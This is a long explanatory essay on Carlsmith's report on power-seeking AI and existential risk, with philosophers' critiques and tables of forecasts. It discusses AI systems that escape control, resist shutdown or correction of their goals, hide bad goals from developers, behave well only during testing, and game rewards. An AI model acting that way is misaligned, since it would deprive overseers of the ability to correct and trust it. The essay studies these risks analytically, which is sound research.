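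Carlsmith's evidence from real systems was thin. He cited an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The players were rewarded only for staying hidden or finding the hiders, yet the hiders learned to lock the blocks in place and then to grab the seekers' ramp before it could be used. He acknowledged that the world was very simple, that it was unclear how much the players planned, and that nobody had tried to discourage the behaviour.

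Most people plan and understand power without trying to take over anything, which makes them an obvious counterexample. Carlsmith answered that they hold back because of their circumstances. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because they are so unlikely to succeed, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He still listed this part of the argument among those where his abstractions were most likely to mislead.

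### Failing in practice and failing on some possible input

Carlsmith counted behaviour as misaligned only if the designers did not intend it and it arose from the system's objectives. An AI meant to make its owner money on the stock market would be misaligned if it stole the money, but only incompetent if it tried to earn it and picked the wrong shares.

He then called a system fully PS-aligned (PS stands for power-seeking) if it would not seek power in misaligned ways on any input that the laws of physics allow, and practically PS-aligned if it does not do so on the inputs it will actually receive. A grid controller that would lock out its engineers only if an asteroid hit the power station is not fully PS-aligned, but it is practically PS-aligned if no asteroid hits.

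The catastrophe in Carlsmith's argument depends only on failures of practical alignment, which developers can avoid by giving the system better objectives, limiting what it is able to do, or controlling the situations it meets. He thought full alignment would be very difficult with anything like current machine learning, where developers select systems by how well they score, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives. He found it much harder to say how difficult practical alignment would be. Proving that full alignment is impossible would therefore not establish his premise about difficulty.

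### Six premises and one multiplication

Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that are practically PS-aligned than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
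| Some deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave a 20% chance that incentives are weak, mostly with a world in mind where narrow or modular systems do the valuable work. On difficulty, he expected tests to reveal many problems before deployment, but thought that developers might overrate their control over a profitable system or race one another to release it. He gave a 35% chance that the damage would stay below the trillion-dollar threshold, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, partly because smaller incidents would give people warning. He wrote that he had not thought much about the last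 premise.

In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives only the new total, so readers cannot tell which premises he had revised. He could have passed 10% without changing any premise's probability by more than 12 percentage points, since 75%, 92%, 46%, 75%, 46% and 95% multiply to just over 10%. He published another version of the argument in 2025.

### What the philosopher's training added

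Carlsmith acknowledged that none of the ideas was new. His contribution was to arrange them as separate premises, so that a reader who disagrees has to identify which one they reject. Someone who thinks advanced AI is a century away rejects the premise about feasibility. Someone who expects companies to prefer specialised tools can accept that APS systems are feasible and reject the premise about incentives. A machine-learning researcher who thinks training will remove dangerous behaviour can accept both and reject the premise about difficulty. In casual discussion, people often treat an objection to any one of these premises as an objection to the whole worry.

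The report's structure made it easy to discuss. The Alignment Newsletter (2021), a digest of research in the field, summarised it as a set of claims that must all be true for the conclusion to follow. One critic, who put the risk many times higher than Carlsmith did, used his premises to find where they disagreed.

Carlsmith explained that "incentives" covers cases where APS systems are merely the cheapest way to get something people want, but he never said how strong "strong" incentives had to be. Years later, readers were still arguing about his 80% estimate for this condition. One thought AI companies' spending was already enough to meet it. Another thought it could still fail, because some other kind of system might be more competitive by the time APS systems became possible.

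### Facts that the argument needs and cannot supply

Carlsmith gave little argument for his 65% estimate of feasibility. He based it on expert opinion and his colleagues' work, including Cotra's model, which gave transformative AI a probability above 65% by 2070. The errors in her compute forecast therefore affect his estimate too. A reader who raises feasibility to 90% because compute has grown and algorithms have improved so quickly gets an overall probability of 7% for the whole argument.

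The premise about incentives depends on whether hard tasks require planning. Carlsmith was wary of assuming they do, because people have often claimed that machines will need the same abilities humans need for a task, and such claims have a poor record. For example, few people would have guessed that a program could play StarCraft at a high level without its makers knowing whether it planned.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had fewer doubts, argued in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) that any AI able to design a machine that does a specific job in the real world must already be planning in the relevant sense, since it has to concentrate on the few consequences that matter. Carlsmith replied that evolution produced squirrels that hide nuts for the winter without being able to work out other ways to survive it. Neither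 man had evidence that settled whether training could produce a system that designs advanced machinery without planning, as a squirrel hides nuts.

Difficulty depends even more on machine learning. Developers will presumably train systems not to seek power wherever they can see them doing it. Carlsmith thought this might help a lot. Soares expected it to remove only the signs that shallow tests can detect, so that the behaviour would return after deployment. One reader of their exchange agreed that this was the crucial question but complained that neither had offered a decisive argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restated the premises as claims that evidence could support or undermine. One was that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in deployment, which a system would need to know to behave well only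 during testing.

Carlsmith consulted specialists. His acknowledgements include Paul Christiano, Jared Kaplan, Rohin Shah and Jacob Steinhardt, who had all worked on machine learning. He warned that the people he talked to most about these issues were heavily selected for being worried about them, and said he had tried to adjust for this, but only hazily.

### How far the answer moves

Multiplying six uncertain numbers makes the result very sensitive to them.

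| Change to Carlsmith's probabilities | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Disempowerment raised from 40% to 50% | 6.4% |
| Feasibility made certain | 7.9% |
| Every premise except the last raised by 10 points | 12% |
| Every premise except the last lowered by 10 points | 1.8% |

Ten percentage points is a small disagreement about events decades away, and it would be hard to find evidence that rules out either set of numbers, yet the results differ by a factor of almost seven. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave answers from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% "depending on my mood". The 5% is therefore best read as a summary of his opinions, and he asked readers to hold the numbers very lightly.

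### Whether multiplying makes the answer too low

Soares thought that the method itself pushed the estimate down. Careful people avoid extreme probabilities and often put each uncertain step near one half. With n steps, the answer tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Six steps give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%, and he found it suspicious that Carlsmith's 5% fell between them. People at his institute call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

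Multiplying the conditional probabilities is mathematically valid, because their product is the chance that all six premises come true. But people find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they estimate the later ones. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI, and that each premise independently has an 80% chance of coming true in a careless world and a 20% chance in a careful one. A forecaster who gives every premise its average probability, 50%, gets 1.6% for all six. The right answer is about 13%, because the first few premises coming true would be strong evidence of a careless world, so the conditional probabilities should start at 50% and climb towards 80%.

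Carlsmith had warned of this bias in the report. In his replies to Soares, he agreed that a common cause might link the premises, such as fast progress in AI or general incompetence in governments. He was less willing to link the difficulty of alignment to how soon AI arrives, since the difficulty is a fact about the technology and the timing mostly is not. He conceded that his 40% for disempowerment might be too low. Soares thought few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to disempower humanity. Anyone who agrees might put the disempowerment premise at 95%, which by itself raises the overall probability to 12%.

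Soares also tried the method on himself. His probabilities for a three-step version of the argument multiplied to 77%, and his quick figures for the six steps came to 69%. Splitting the argument lowered his estimate by eight points, so the bias he described is real. But he still reached 69% using Carlsmith's six steps, so most of the difference between the two men comes from what they believe about AI and about how sensibly people will respond to it. Carlsmith said much the same, noting that he gave weight to the hopeful possibility on many questions where Soares was over 90% sure of the bad one, and that these differences add up.

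Carlsmith's more general reply was that some claims do consist of many parts. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should multiply the probabilities of the parts. The skill is to split an argument into as many steps as it really has. He thought the case for catastrophe had at least three: AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it.

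He had also put a three-step version in the report's appendix, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. This is a weak check, because he had tried to make all his numbers agree and was by then used to thinking in six steps. The short version covers every scenario in the long one and some others, so its total should be at least as high, but it comes to 4.6% against 5.1%, a difference well within rounding.

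Another version in the appendix restates the premises as ways in which things turn out fine. Soares objected that this keeps the same structure, since people survive if any one of the hopeful claims is true. He wanted an argument in which survival requires several things at once, and offered one with made-up numbers. People would need at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but doubted that all three were necessary. If people had a 50% chance of surviving without all three, the same numbers would give a 61% chance of survival overall.

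A reader of the public draft objected more simply that 5% amounts to 95% confidence that nothing of the kind will happen by 2070, and that this is a lot of confidence to have about AI. Someone with forecasting experience replied that good forecasters often split questions into steps, because people tend to overestimate the probability of dramatic events when they consider them whole.

### Other routes to catastrophe

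The product is the probability that every premise holds, so it leaves out catastrophes in which one of them fails. Carlsmith called his estimate a lower bound for that reason. He pointed out that somebody might accidentally release a dangerous system that did not look attractive to deploy, or build one out of scientific curiosity. A system that falls short of the APS definition might also seek power. He allowed a percentage point or two for such cases, and told Soares that they did not account for anything close to half of the risk as he saw it. If they did, the total would be about 10%.

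Another reviewer thought the premises wrongly focused on how likely particular AI systems are to disempower humanity, when safety requires a lasting state in which no developer anywhere deploys a system that would do so. The reviewer wanted forecasters to think about which positions would let them win, as players of strategy board games do. Carlsmith replied that the probability of reaching a good future was too broad a question, since it also depends on how people use AI systems that work as intended and on dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that a state in which nobody deploys dangerous systems is important, and that the report could perhaps have stressed it more.

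The probability of the premise about a trillion dollars of damage depends heavily on the number of developers. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of causing a failure that large, the chance of at least one such failure would be 65%, which is Carlsmith's figure. With thirty developers it would be 96%.

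## Academic philosophers on the power-seeking argument

Before philosophers took up Carlsmith's argument in journals, four of them reviewed his draft at Open Philanthropy's request. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2021) collects their comments and some of his responses. The reviewers were David Thorstad (Vanderbilt University), Christian Tarsney, David Wallace (University of Pittsburgh) and Benjamin Levinstein (University of Illinois), whose review Carlsmith added in 2023. Each gave probabilities for the premises, showing which ones they doubted.

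Philosophers have since claimed that the report's reasoning has gaps and that some of its premises lack evidence. Its publication outside peer review has also raised questions. An author can close a gap in reasoning by adding a premise, but missing evidence can only come from facts about real AI systems. Publishing without peer review makes errors harder to catch, but it doesn't make the conclusion false.

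### Four reviewers and the premises they doubted

Wallace, a philosopher of physics, disputed the premise that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, giving it a 10% probability. He suspected that people would have to understand an AI's goals to build such a system at all, and doubted that developers would teach it goals through anything as crude as training data. If he was right, alignment would also be easier, because developers would understand a system's goals by the time they could build it. Carlsmith assumes instead that developers select systems by their scores without understanding their objectives, which is how they have worked so far. Thorstad (2026), a critic of the argument, acknowledges in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even current systems remain difficult to interpret.

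Tarsney was more hopeful that people would avoid failures on the trillion-dollar scale. He also questioned the last premise on moral grounds. He thought that in some scenarios where AI systems take power, people should perhaps have given it to them. Losing power to a system with a fair claim to it would be less obviously a catastrophe. Carlsmith admitted he had not thought much about this premise.

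Levinstein thought Carlsmith had neglected several things that affect whether AI could disempower people. Well-behaved AI systems might hold the others in check, and people have advantages besides intelligence, but people might also hand power over voluntarily. He still estimated a higher overall risk than Carlsmith, mainly because he expected alignment to be harder. He also pointed out that people are not especially power-seeking. Carlsmith had attributed this restraint to people's circumstances, and suggested that developers might learn from it how to keep control of imperfect AI systems.

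Thorstad gave the alignment premise a probability of 0.1%, compared with Carlsmith's 40%, and was almost as sceptical about permanent disempowerment. He wanted a clearer account of planning and strategic awareness, and a positive argument that AI systems will seek power. Carlsmith replied that instrumental convergence is only part of the case. He said one must also judge how hard it is to control a system's objectives, abilities and circumstances before concluding that it will seek power on the inputs it actually receives.

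### From useful to catastrophic

*Alignment report reviewer questions*, Ben Garfinkel's review of the same draft, restates the disputed step. Most possible objectives, for a system with a rich enough model of the world, make some misaligned way of gaining power the best course of action. Garfinkel was sceptical of the step in this form, and Thorstad has spent several years taking it apart. He separates three claims that writers often run together:

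- Power would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue power.
- They will probably pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The first claim is nearly trivial. In 2023, on his blog *Reflective Altruism*, Thorstad remarked that toddlers and toads would also be better placed to get what they want if they controlled more resources. The post was part of a series, "Exaggerating the risks", that also examined estimates of the danger from climate change and pandemics. He complained that Carlsmith had argued mainly for the first claim, although the report's conclusion depends on the third.

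Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone arguing from the usefulness of power to catastrophe therefore has to show that AI systems will care so little about such things that they will accept humanity's ruin to gain power. Thorstad finds that much of the literature, including papers by philosophers who take the risk seriously, relies on the claim that power is useful where it needs this stronger claim.

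The criticism is fair for the report's section on instrumental convergence, but the report as a whole did consider the drawbacks of seeking power. Carlsmith gave the example of hiring Bob, a contractor who wants money for himself. The arrangement works because Carlsmith pays Bob, keeps him out of the company bank account and lives in a society that punishes theft. If Bob were a much better hacker, the arrangement could fail. Carlsmith's case therefore depends on how well people can restrain systems more capable than themselves, and his support on that question comes mostly from his premise about difficulty.

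### A system with random preferences

A small calculation shows how well the usefulness of power predicts behaviour. Suppose an AI system can accept shutdown, keep working under supervision, or try to escape. Shutdown leads to one possible outcome, supervised work to two and successful escape to ten. Each of these 13 outcomes gets a random value between 0 and 1, and a failed escape is worth 0. The system chooses the option with the highest expected value.

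When escape always works, the system picks the option containing its favourite outcome. Each outcome is equally likely to be the favourite, so the system escapes with probability 10/13 (77%) and accepts shutdown with probability 1/13 (8%). It usually escapes, even though nobody gave it an interest in power, because escape offers more possible outcomes.

| Version of the example | Probability that the system escapes |
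|---|---|
| Escape always works | 77% |
| Escape works nine times in ten | 56% |
| Escape works half the time | 10% |
| Escape always works, but the system counts the harm to people as a loss of 0.5 | 8% |
| Escape always works, but 30 harmless outcomes replace shutdown | 24% |

The probability falls quickly because a 50% chance of failure halves the value of the best outside outcome, and that halved value must still exceed the values of all three others. A moderate dislike of harming people has about the same effect. We can therefore infer little from the fact that escape opens up more outcomes if the system might fail or has some decent values.

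The example also doesn't cover what happens after an escape. The ten outcomes might include ruling the world, or they might all consist of writing poetry in private. To conclude that a catastrophe would follow, one must also assume that the system's favourite outcomes involve taking things people need.

### What the theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind in 2021. In their model, an agent moves through a set of states with rewards attached. The example assumes that values are spread evenly, but they started from any assignment of rewards and considered every way of shuffling those rewards among the states. If one option leads to everything another does, up to relabelling, and possibly more, at least as many of the shuffles favour the first option as the second. Shutdown is a state that leads nowhere else, so agents in the model tend to avoid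 it. Turner and colleagues conjectured that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but disputes the conclusions drawn from it. In one example, an agent values shutdown at 3, each of two states in one room at 2, and each of two states in another room at 1, so it shuts itself down. Swapping the 3 with a 1 or a 2 would send it into one of the rooms, as would most ways of reshuffling these values among the outcomes. But the agent acts on the values it has. Similarly, a decent man who meets an old lady at a crossing can help, rob, blackmail or murder her, and most reshufflings of his values would make him a criminal. Adding more crimes to his options would increase the share of reshufflings that make him a criminal, but it wouldn't make him any more dangerous.

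This analogy works because we know that upbringing usually gives people some concern for old ladies. Carlsmith and Thorstad disagree about whether training does the same for an AI system. Thorstad argues that the theorem cannot settle this because its model does not include training.

He also imagines adding a "Dreamland" to the model, a group of connected states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there, so developers could make agents safe by telling them about it. One could reply that a clever agent would see all these states as roughly the same, but that means giving up counting states, which was the reason for expecting the agent to avoid shutdown.

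Thorstad's remaining objection is that the theorem is about a different claim. Avoiding shutdown would make a system harder to stop if it were already trying to disempower people, but it does not explain why the system would try. In the theorem, power means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want that kind of power to save whales. Carlsmith had deliberately avoided models of agents maximising utility, so the weaknesses of these theorems do not count directly against his report, but they do remove what had looked like independent mathematical support for his side. Thorstad's earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), raised five challenges to results of this kind.

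### Which tendencies survive the mathematics

J. Dmitri Gallow put a similar question in terms of decision theory. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft he wrote during a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, he imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia and asked what she would probably do if her desires were picked at random. *Instrumental Divergence*, the later version, finds that Sia leans towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that give her more choices later.

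The tendency to keep options open resembles power-seeking but gives limited support to the claim that an AI would attempt a takeover. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering people might close options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to deal with. An attempt to seize power is also a gamble, which runs against the tendency to leave less to chance. Gallow compared this to his own attitude to wealth. A billion dollars would help him do what he wants, but he does not pursue it because trying would demand too much of him and probably fail. He concluded that these tendencies give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that superintelligence would by default lead to catastrophe.

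*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), by Tarsney, who had reviewed Carlsmith's draft, defines degrees of instrumental convergence for an agent whose utility function comes from a random process. A ranking of options is weakly convergent if, whatever the random process, the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked option as the lower. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if the agent is almost certain to. In the 13-outcome example, a system choosing only between supervised work and shutdown would pick the work two times in three. It would be almost certain to refuse shutdown only if the alternative had hundreds of outcomes.

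Tarsney found some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but doubted that it predicts much, because we can't always rank options by power without knowing what the agent wants. He thought it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. The table shows a similar pattern, since the system escapes in most cases only when escape is likely to work.

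Carlsmith has moved towards the same position. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, which he wrote after the report, points out that the classic arguments rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over easily. In the discussion that followed, he conceded that his treatment of instrumental convergence was one of the weakest parts of the 2021 report. He said he knew of no clean argument for expecting dangerous power-seeking from systems that cannot easily take over by many different routes, and that there was mostly a catalogue of difficulties, which become more worrying as takeover gets easier. This accepts much of what Thorstad and Gallow had said, but he still worries about very capable systems. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* he called it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AI to turn down power if it has strange drives.

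### Objections to other steps

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. They reason that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to a goal it has, because the old goal is no longer its own. The question matters because a system that protects its goals would resist correction.

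Gallow's finding seems to conflict with theirs, but he was asking what an agent with random desires would probably choose, and an agent can tend to do something that rationality doesn't require. Their argument also doesn't remove the practical worry. An AI system that knows its engineers plan to change its goals next week can predict that the change will stop it from achieving its current goals. It may act on that prediction whether or not rationality requires it to.

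In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin challenges an earlier step in the argument. The claim that power promotes most goals requires an account of what promoting a goal is. On one familiar account, an action promotes a goal if it makes achieving the goal more probable. Sharadin argues that neither this account nor the main alternative can support a dangerous version of Bostrom's thesis.

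*Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* invites discussion of its writers' paper in the journal *Ratio*, which argues that the standard argument for existential risk from AI commits a plain fallacy. The argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is possible and would escape human control. Its second, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. The paper contends that "intelligence" refers to a broad general ability in the first premise but only to skill at choosing means in the second, so the conclusion does not follow. Carlsmith's version avoids this objection because it defines advanced capability by the tasks a system can do.

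Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, also does not bear on much of Carlsmith's report. It disputes the idea that AI will improve itself until it is vastly more intelligent than people, partly because good ideas get harder to find and physical bottlenecks slow progress. But Carlsmith had written that he focused less than other writers on self-improvement and on one system coming to dominate the world. Slow progress would lower his probability that APS systems arrive by 2070 and give people longer to react, without removing any step of his argument.

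### The missing evidence about training

Random preferences stand in for ignorance about what AI systems will want. If critics are right that very little follows from this ignorance, defenders of the argument have to say what goals training will produce, and they usually answer that the goals will be misaligned. Thorstad objects that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. Catastrophe requires a system that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or values something else so much that the gain outweighs it.

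Thorstad considers the standard reasons for expecting such systems. Developers may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, a system meant to stack a red block on a blue one was rewarded for the height of the red block's top when it let go. The system learned to stand the red block upright and then let it fall. A system may also learn a goal that fits its training but fails elsewhere. One agent trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were simple systems, and that modern language models understand instructions and morality much better. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

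The refusal is weak evidence because it shows only that the model can recognise a monstrous plan when someone describes one. The dispute is about what a system would do when it finds a plan by itself and expects to gain from it. Thorstad himself distinguishes between what would help an agent achieve a goal and what the agent will do, and a system could likewise know that a plan is wrong and still carry it out. His stronger point is that the standard examples of misdirected goals involve far less misalignment than the argument requires, so a defender has to explain why the problem would grow with capability instead of shrinking.

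Leonard Dung set out a version of the case for human disempowerment in the journal *AI and Society* in 2024, and Richard Ngo and Adam Bales have defended another. Ngo and Bales stress that developers may fail to notice bad goals, because AI systems are hard to interpret and a system with bad goals has a reason to hide them. Thorstad accepts that detection is difficult. This difficulty means that good behaviour in tests would not show that a system is safe, but it is not evidence that the system has bad goals.

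Bales has also questioned whether advanced AI would maximise expected utility, and has argued that several things people might mean by "disempowerment" fall well short of an existential catastrophe. In 2024 he, William D'Alessandro and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini surveyed the arguments for catastrophic risk in *Philosophy Compass*. They set aside accidents and deliberate misuse by people and concentrated on systems that pursue goals of their own. They treat the problem of power-seeking as relying on the orthogonality thesis and on the disputed step, instrumental convergence. They define instrumental convergence as the claim that acquiring resources, self-improvement and resisting shutdown are useful for many goals, which is the weakest of Thorstad's three claims.

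Other defenders think we already know much about what future systems will want. They expect companies to build AI workers that reliably pursue long-term goals and put some people's welfare ahead of others', so doing their jobs will bring these systems into conflict with the rest of humanity. This argument is better than one about random preferences because it starts from what companies have reason to build, but it establishes only that there will be conflict. A critic pointed out that countries often have conflicting aims without destroying one another. The defenders sympathized with the general point but replied that conflicts with AI might differ from conflicts between states.

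Researchers have begun to look for power-seeking during training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats the philosophers' objections as changing what the evidence has to show, but not as a reason to drop the worry. It tests versions of OLMo-3, an openly released language model, saved during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The test has six groups of questions based on the classic list of convergent drives. A second model scores each answer between 0 and 1, and the study reports the share that score above 0.5. Because the test covers only what the model writes, it can show whether this kind of training makes the model's answers more or less power-seeking, but not whether the model would act that way.

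### Publication outside peer review

Carlsmith's employer, which had an interest in the question, published his report as a technical report. In print, Thorstad does little to address this beyond listing the report among "policy reports", separately from the academic papers on the subject. He is more concerned with how people use such arguments. Governments have held summits and drafted laws in response to existential risk from AI, and he thinks this degree of concern requires a correspondingly strong argument.

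A journal editor might have improved Carlsmith's 2021 report. Thorstad asked for a positive argument that AI systems will seek power, and a journal could have required one before publication. Open Philanthropy instead published his objection alongside the report, and Carlsmith was free to leave the section unchanged. Journal conventions would also have helped with credit. After the essay on takeover being easy appeared, a reader complained that Thorstad, Gallow and others had made similar points for years and that Carlsmith had cited none of them. The reader also claimed that the 2021 report had ignored the costs of seizing power. Carlsmith quoted its passages on those costs and added the missing citations, and the reader withdrew the attack and apologised.

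Few journals, however, would have printed the whole report, and journals seldom publish referees' comments or show how far each referee disagrees. Peer review has not produced agreement either. *Philosophical Studies* has published both a paper by Gallow that gives limited support to goal preservation and one by Southan and his co-authors arguing that rationality does not require it.

The funded reports and academic philosophy are also less separate than they look. Gallow worked on his criticism during a fellowship run by the Center for AI Safety, which organised a public statement on AI risk. Southan, Ward and Semler developed theirs through a project of the Future Impact Group and the Global Priorities Institute, and met in a reading group that Bales led. In 2025 Carlsmith published a shorter version of his argument in *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press), which Thorstad co-edited.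 Thorstad's 2026 critique takes its statement of the six premises from that chapter.

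## The power-seeking estimate set against other forecasts and later events

Carlsmith's 5% was one philosopher's estimate of events that might be decades away, and his academic critics responded mostly with arguments. Open Philanthropy also collected probabilities. Twelve reviewers of the draft agreed to publish theirs, and Open Philanthropy later paid for forecasts from 21 superforecasters. An economist who works on AI also reviewed the draft but declined to make the review public.

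### Twelve reviewers

Each percentage assumes that all the premises to its left are true.

| Reviewer | Field | Feasible by 2070 | Strong incentives | Alignment much harder | $1 trillion of damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Machine learning | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Anonymous engineer on an AI research team | Machine learning | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
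| Anonymous academic computer scientist | Machine learning | Over 99% | 50% | No answer | Over 80% | Far below 1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.001% |
| Benjamin Levinstein | Philosophy | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Christian Tarsney | Philosophy | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Thorstad | Philosophy | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| David Wallace | Philosophy | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | No answer | 2% |
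| Daniel Kokotajlo | Forecasting | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | Forecasting | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Economics | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | AI governance | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Nate Soares | AI alignment theory | 85% | Not separate | 95% | 95% for this and the next two together | | | Over 77% |
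| Carlsmith (2021) | Philosophy | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |

The reviewers' median overall estimate is about 3%, close to Carlsmith's, but the highest estimate is several million times the lowest. The computer scientist may have given the last premise a tiny probability because they misread the question.

The three reviewers from machine learning agreed more about the technology than about its consequences. Each thought APS systems at least as likely to be feasible as Carlsmith did, and each gave a 50% chance of strong incentives to build and deploy them, well below his 80%. The engineer thought a trillion dollars of damage unlikely because early accidents would lead people to correct the systems, and suspected that developers might need better control over an AI's decisions before they could make it more capable. The computer scientist expected the damage but saw hardly any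 chance of disempowerment. Nanda put the chances of both above 60%, and complained that Carlsmith had treated deployment as a rational weighing of costs and benefits and said too little about people's biases. Their disagreement isn't surprising, since expertise in machine learning offers no special insight into how governments and companies respond to accidents.

Some reviewers doubted the totals they got by multiplying their own estimates. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall because he shared Soares's worry that splitting the argument into steps biases the answer downwards. Garfinkel's multiply to 0.4%, and he later wrote that this had surprised him and that he would have guessed a couple of per cent.

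### The superforecasters

The FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the second project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took it over after FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy says it gave a $231,000 contract to Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters. Good Judgment recruited 21 superforecasters, ten of whom it classed as AI experts. The 21 reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave probabilities for his premises. They also said whether multiplying those probabilities gave a different answer from estimating the risk directly, and forecast when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to end in catastrophe.

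The superforecasters worked alone in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another, let other superforecasters join, and collected final forecasts in May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, working alone | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
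| Alignment much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the technology but much less pessimistic about what would follow. Their final medians imply a 42% chance that APS systems will be feasible, people will have strong reasons to build them and alignment will be much harder, compared with his 21%. If all three conditions hold, his figures imply a 25% chance of existential catastrophe and theirs imply 0.5%, about fifty times less.

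Knowing about AI made little difference to the estimates. The median overall probability was about 0.15% among the ten AI experts and roughly 0.3% to 0.4% among the other eleven. Some answers were hard to interpret. One AI expert gave probabilities for the premises that multiply to 0.4% but an overall probability of 15%, and one of the other eleven answered "20% or around 0%".

The superforecasters' answers to the extra questions were less reassuring. Their final median probabilities of AGI were 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming AGI arrives by 2070, they estimated a 6% chance that losing control of it would drive humanity extinct or drastically curtail its future by 2200. Part of the gap between this figure and their 1% estimate for Carlsmith's question must come from the longer period, since his question stops at 2070.

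Carlsmith did not move far towards the superforecasters' estimates. He wrote that their written reviews had not persuaded him, that they have less of a track record on distant questions, and that whether disempowerment amounts to catastrophe is largely a matter of ethics. He also admitted that higher numbers from them would have made him more confident, so to be consistent he had to become somewhat less confident.

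### What unresolved forecasts can show

Superforecasters are usually trusted for their record of accurate predictions, but nobody has a record of predicting AI takeover. The next best evidence would be that people who forecast well over a few years tend to share a view of the long-run danger. The Forecasting Research Institute checked this among participants in its 2022 tournament and found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk were all close to zero. The superforecasters' general accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer their 1% to Carlsmith's 5%, and their underestimates of AI progress in that tournament give only a weak reason to prefer his.

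Agreement between reviewers is also weaker evidence than it looks. All of them had read Carlsmith's report, which includes his own probabilities, and all had to use his six steps. Their estimates for incentives cluster around 80%, perhaps partly because his was 80%. The superforecasters who discussed the questions in 2023 also influenced one another, as intended, so there were fewer independent opinions than participants. It is uncertain how deeply forecasters engage with arguments in such exercises. A participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament said there was barely any arguing in their group.

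The spread of estimates is more useful because it shows where forecasters disagree. Thorstad and Kokotajlo gave almost the same probability for feasibility, 75% and 77%, but gave 0.1% and 75% for the difficulty of alignment. Both had read the same report, so at least one of them weighed the evidence badly, though we can't tell which from the estimates alone. For these two, evidence about alignment would matter more than evidence about how fast AI is improving.

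### Building and using systems that plan

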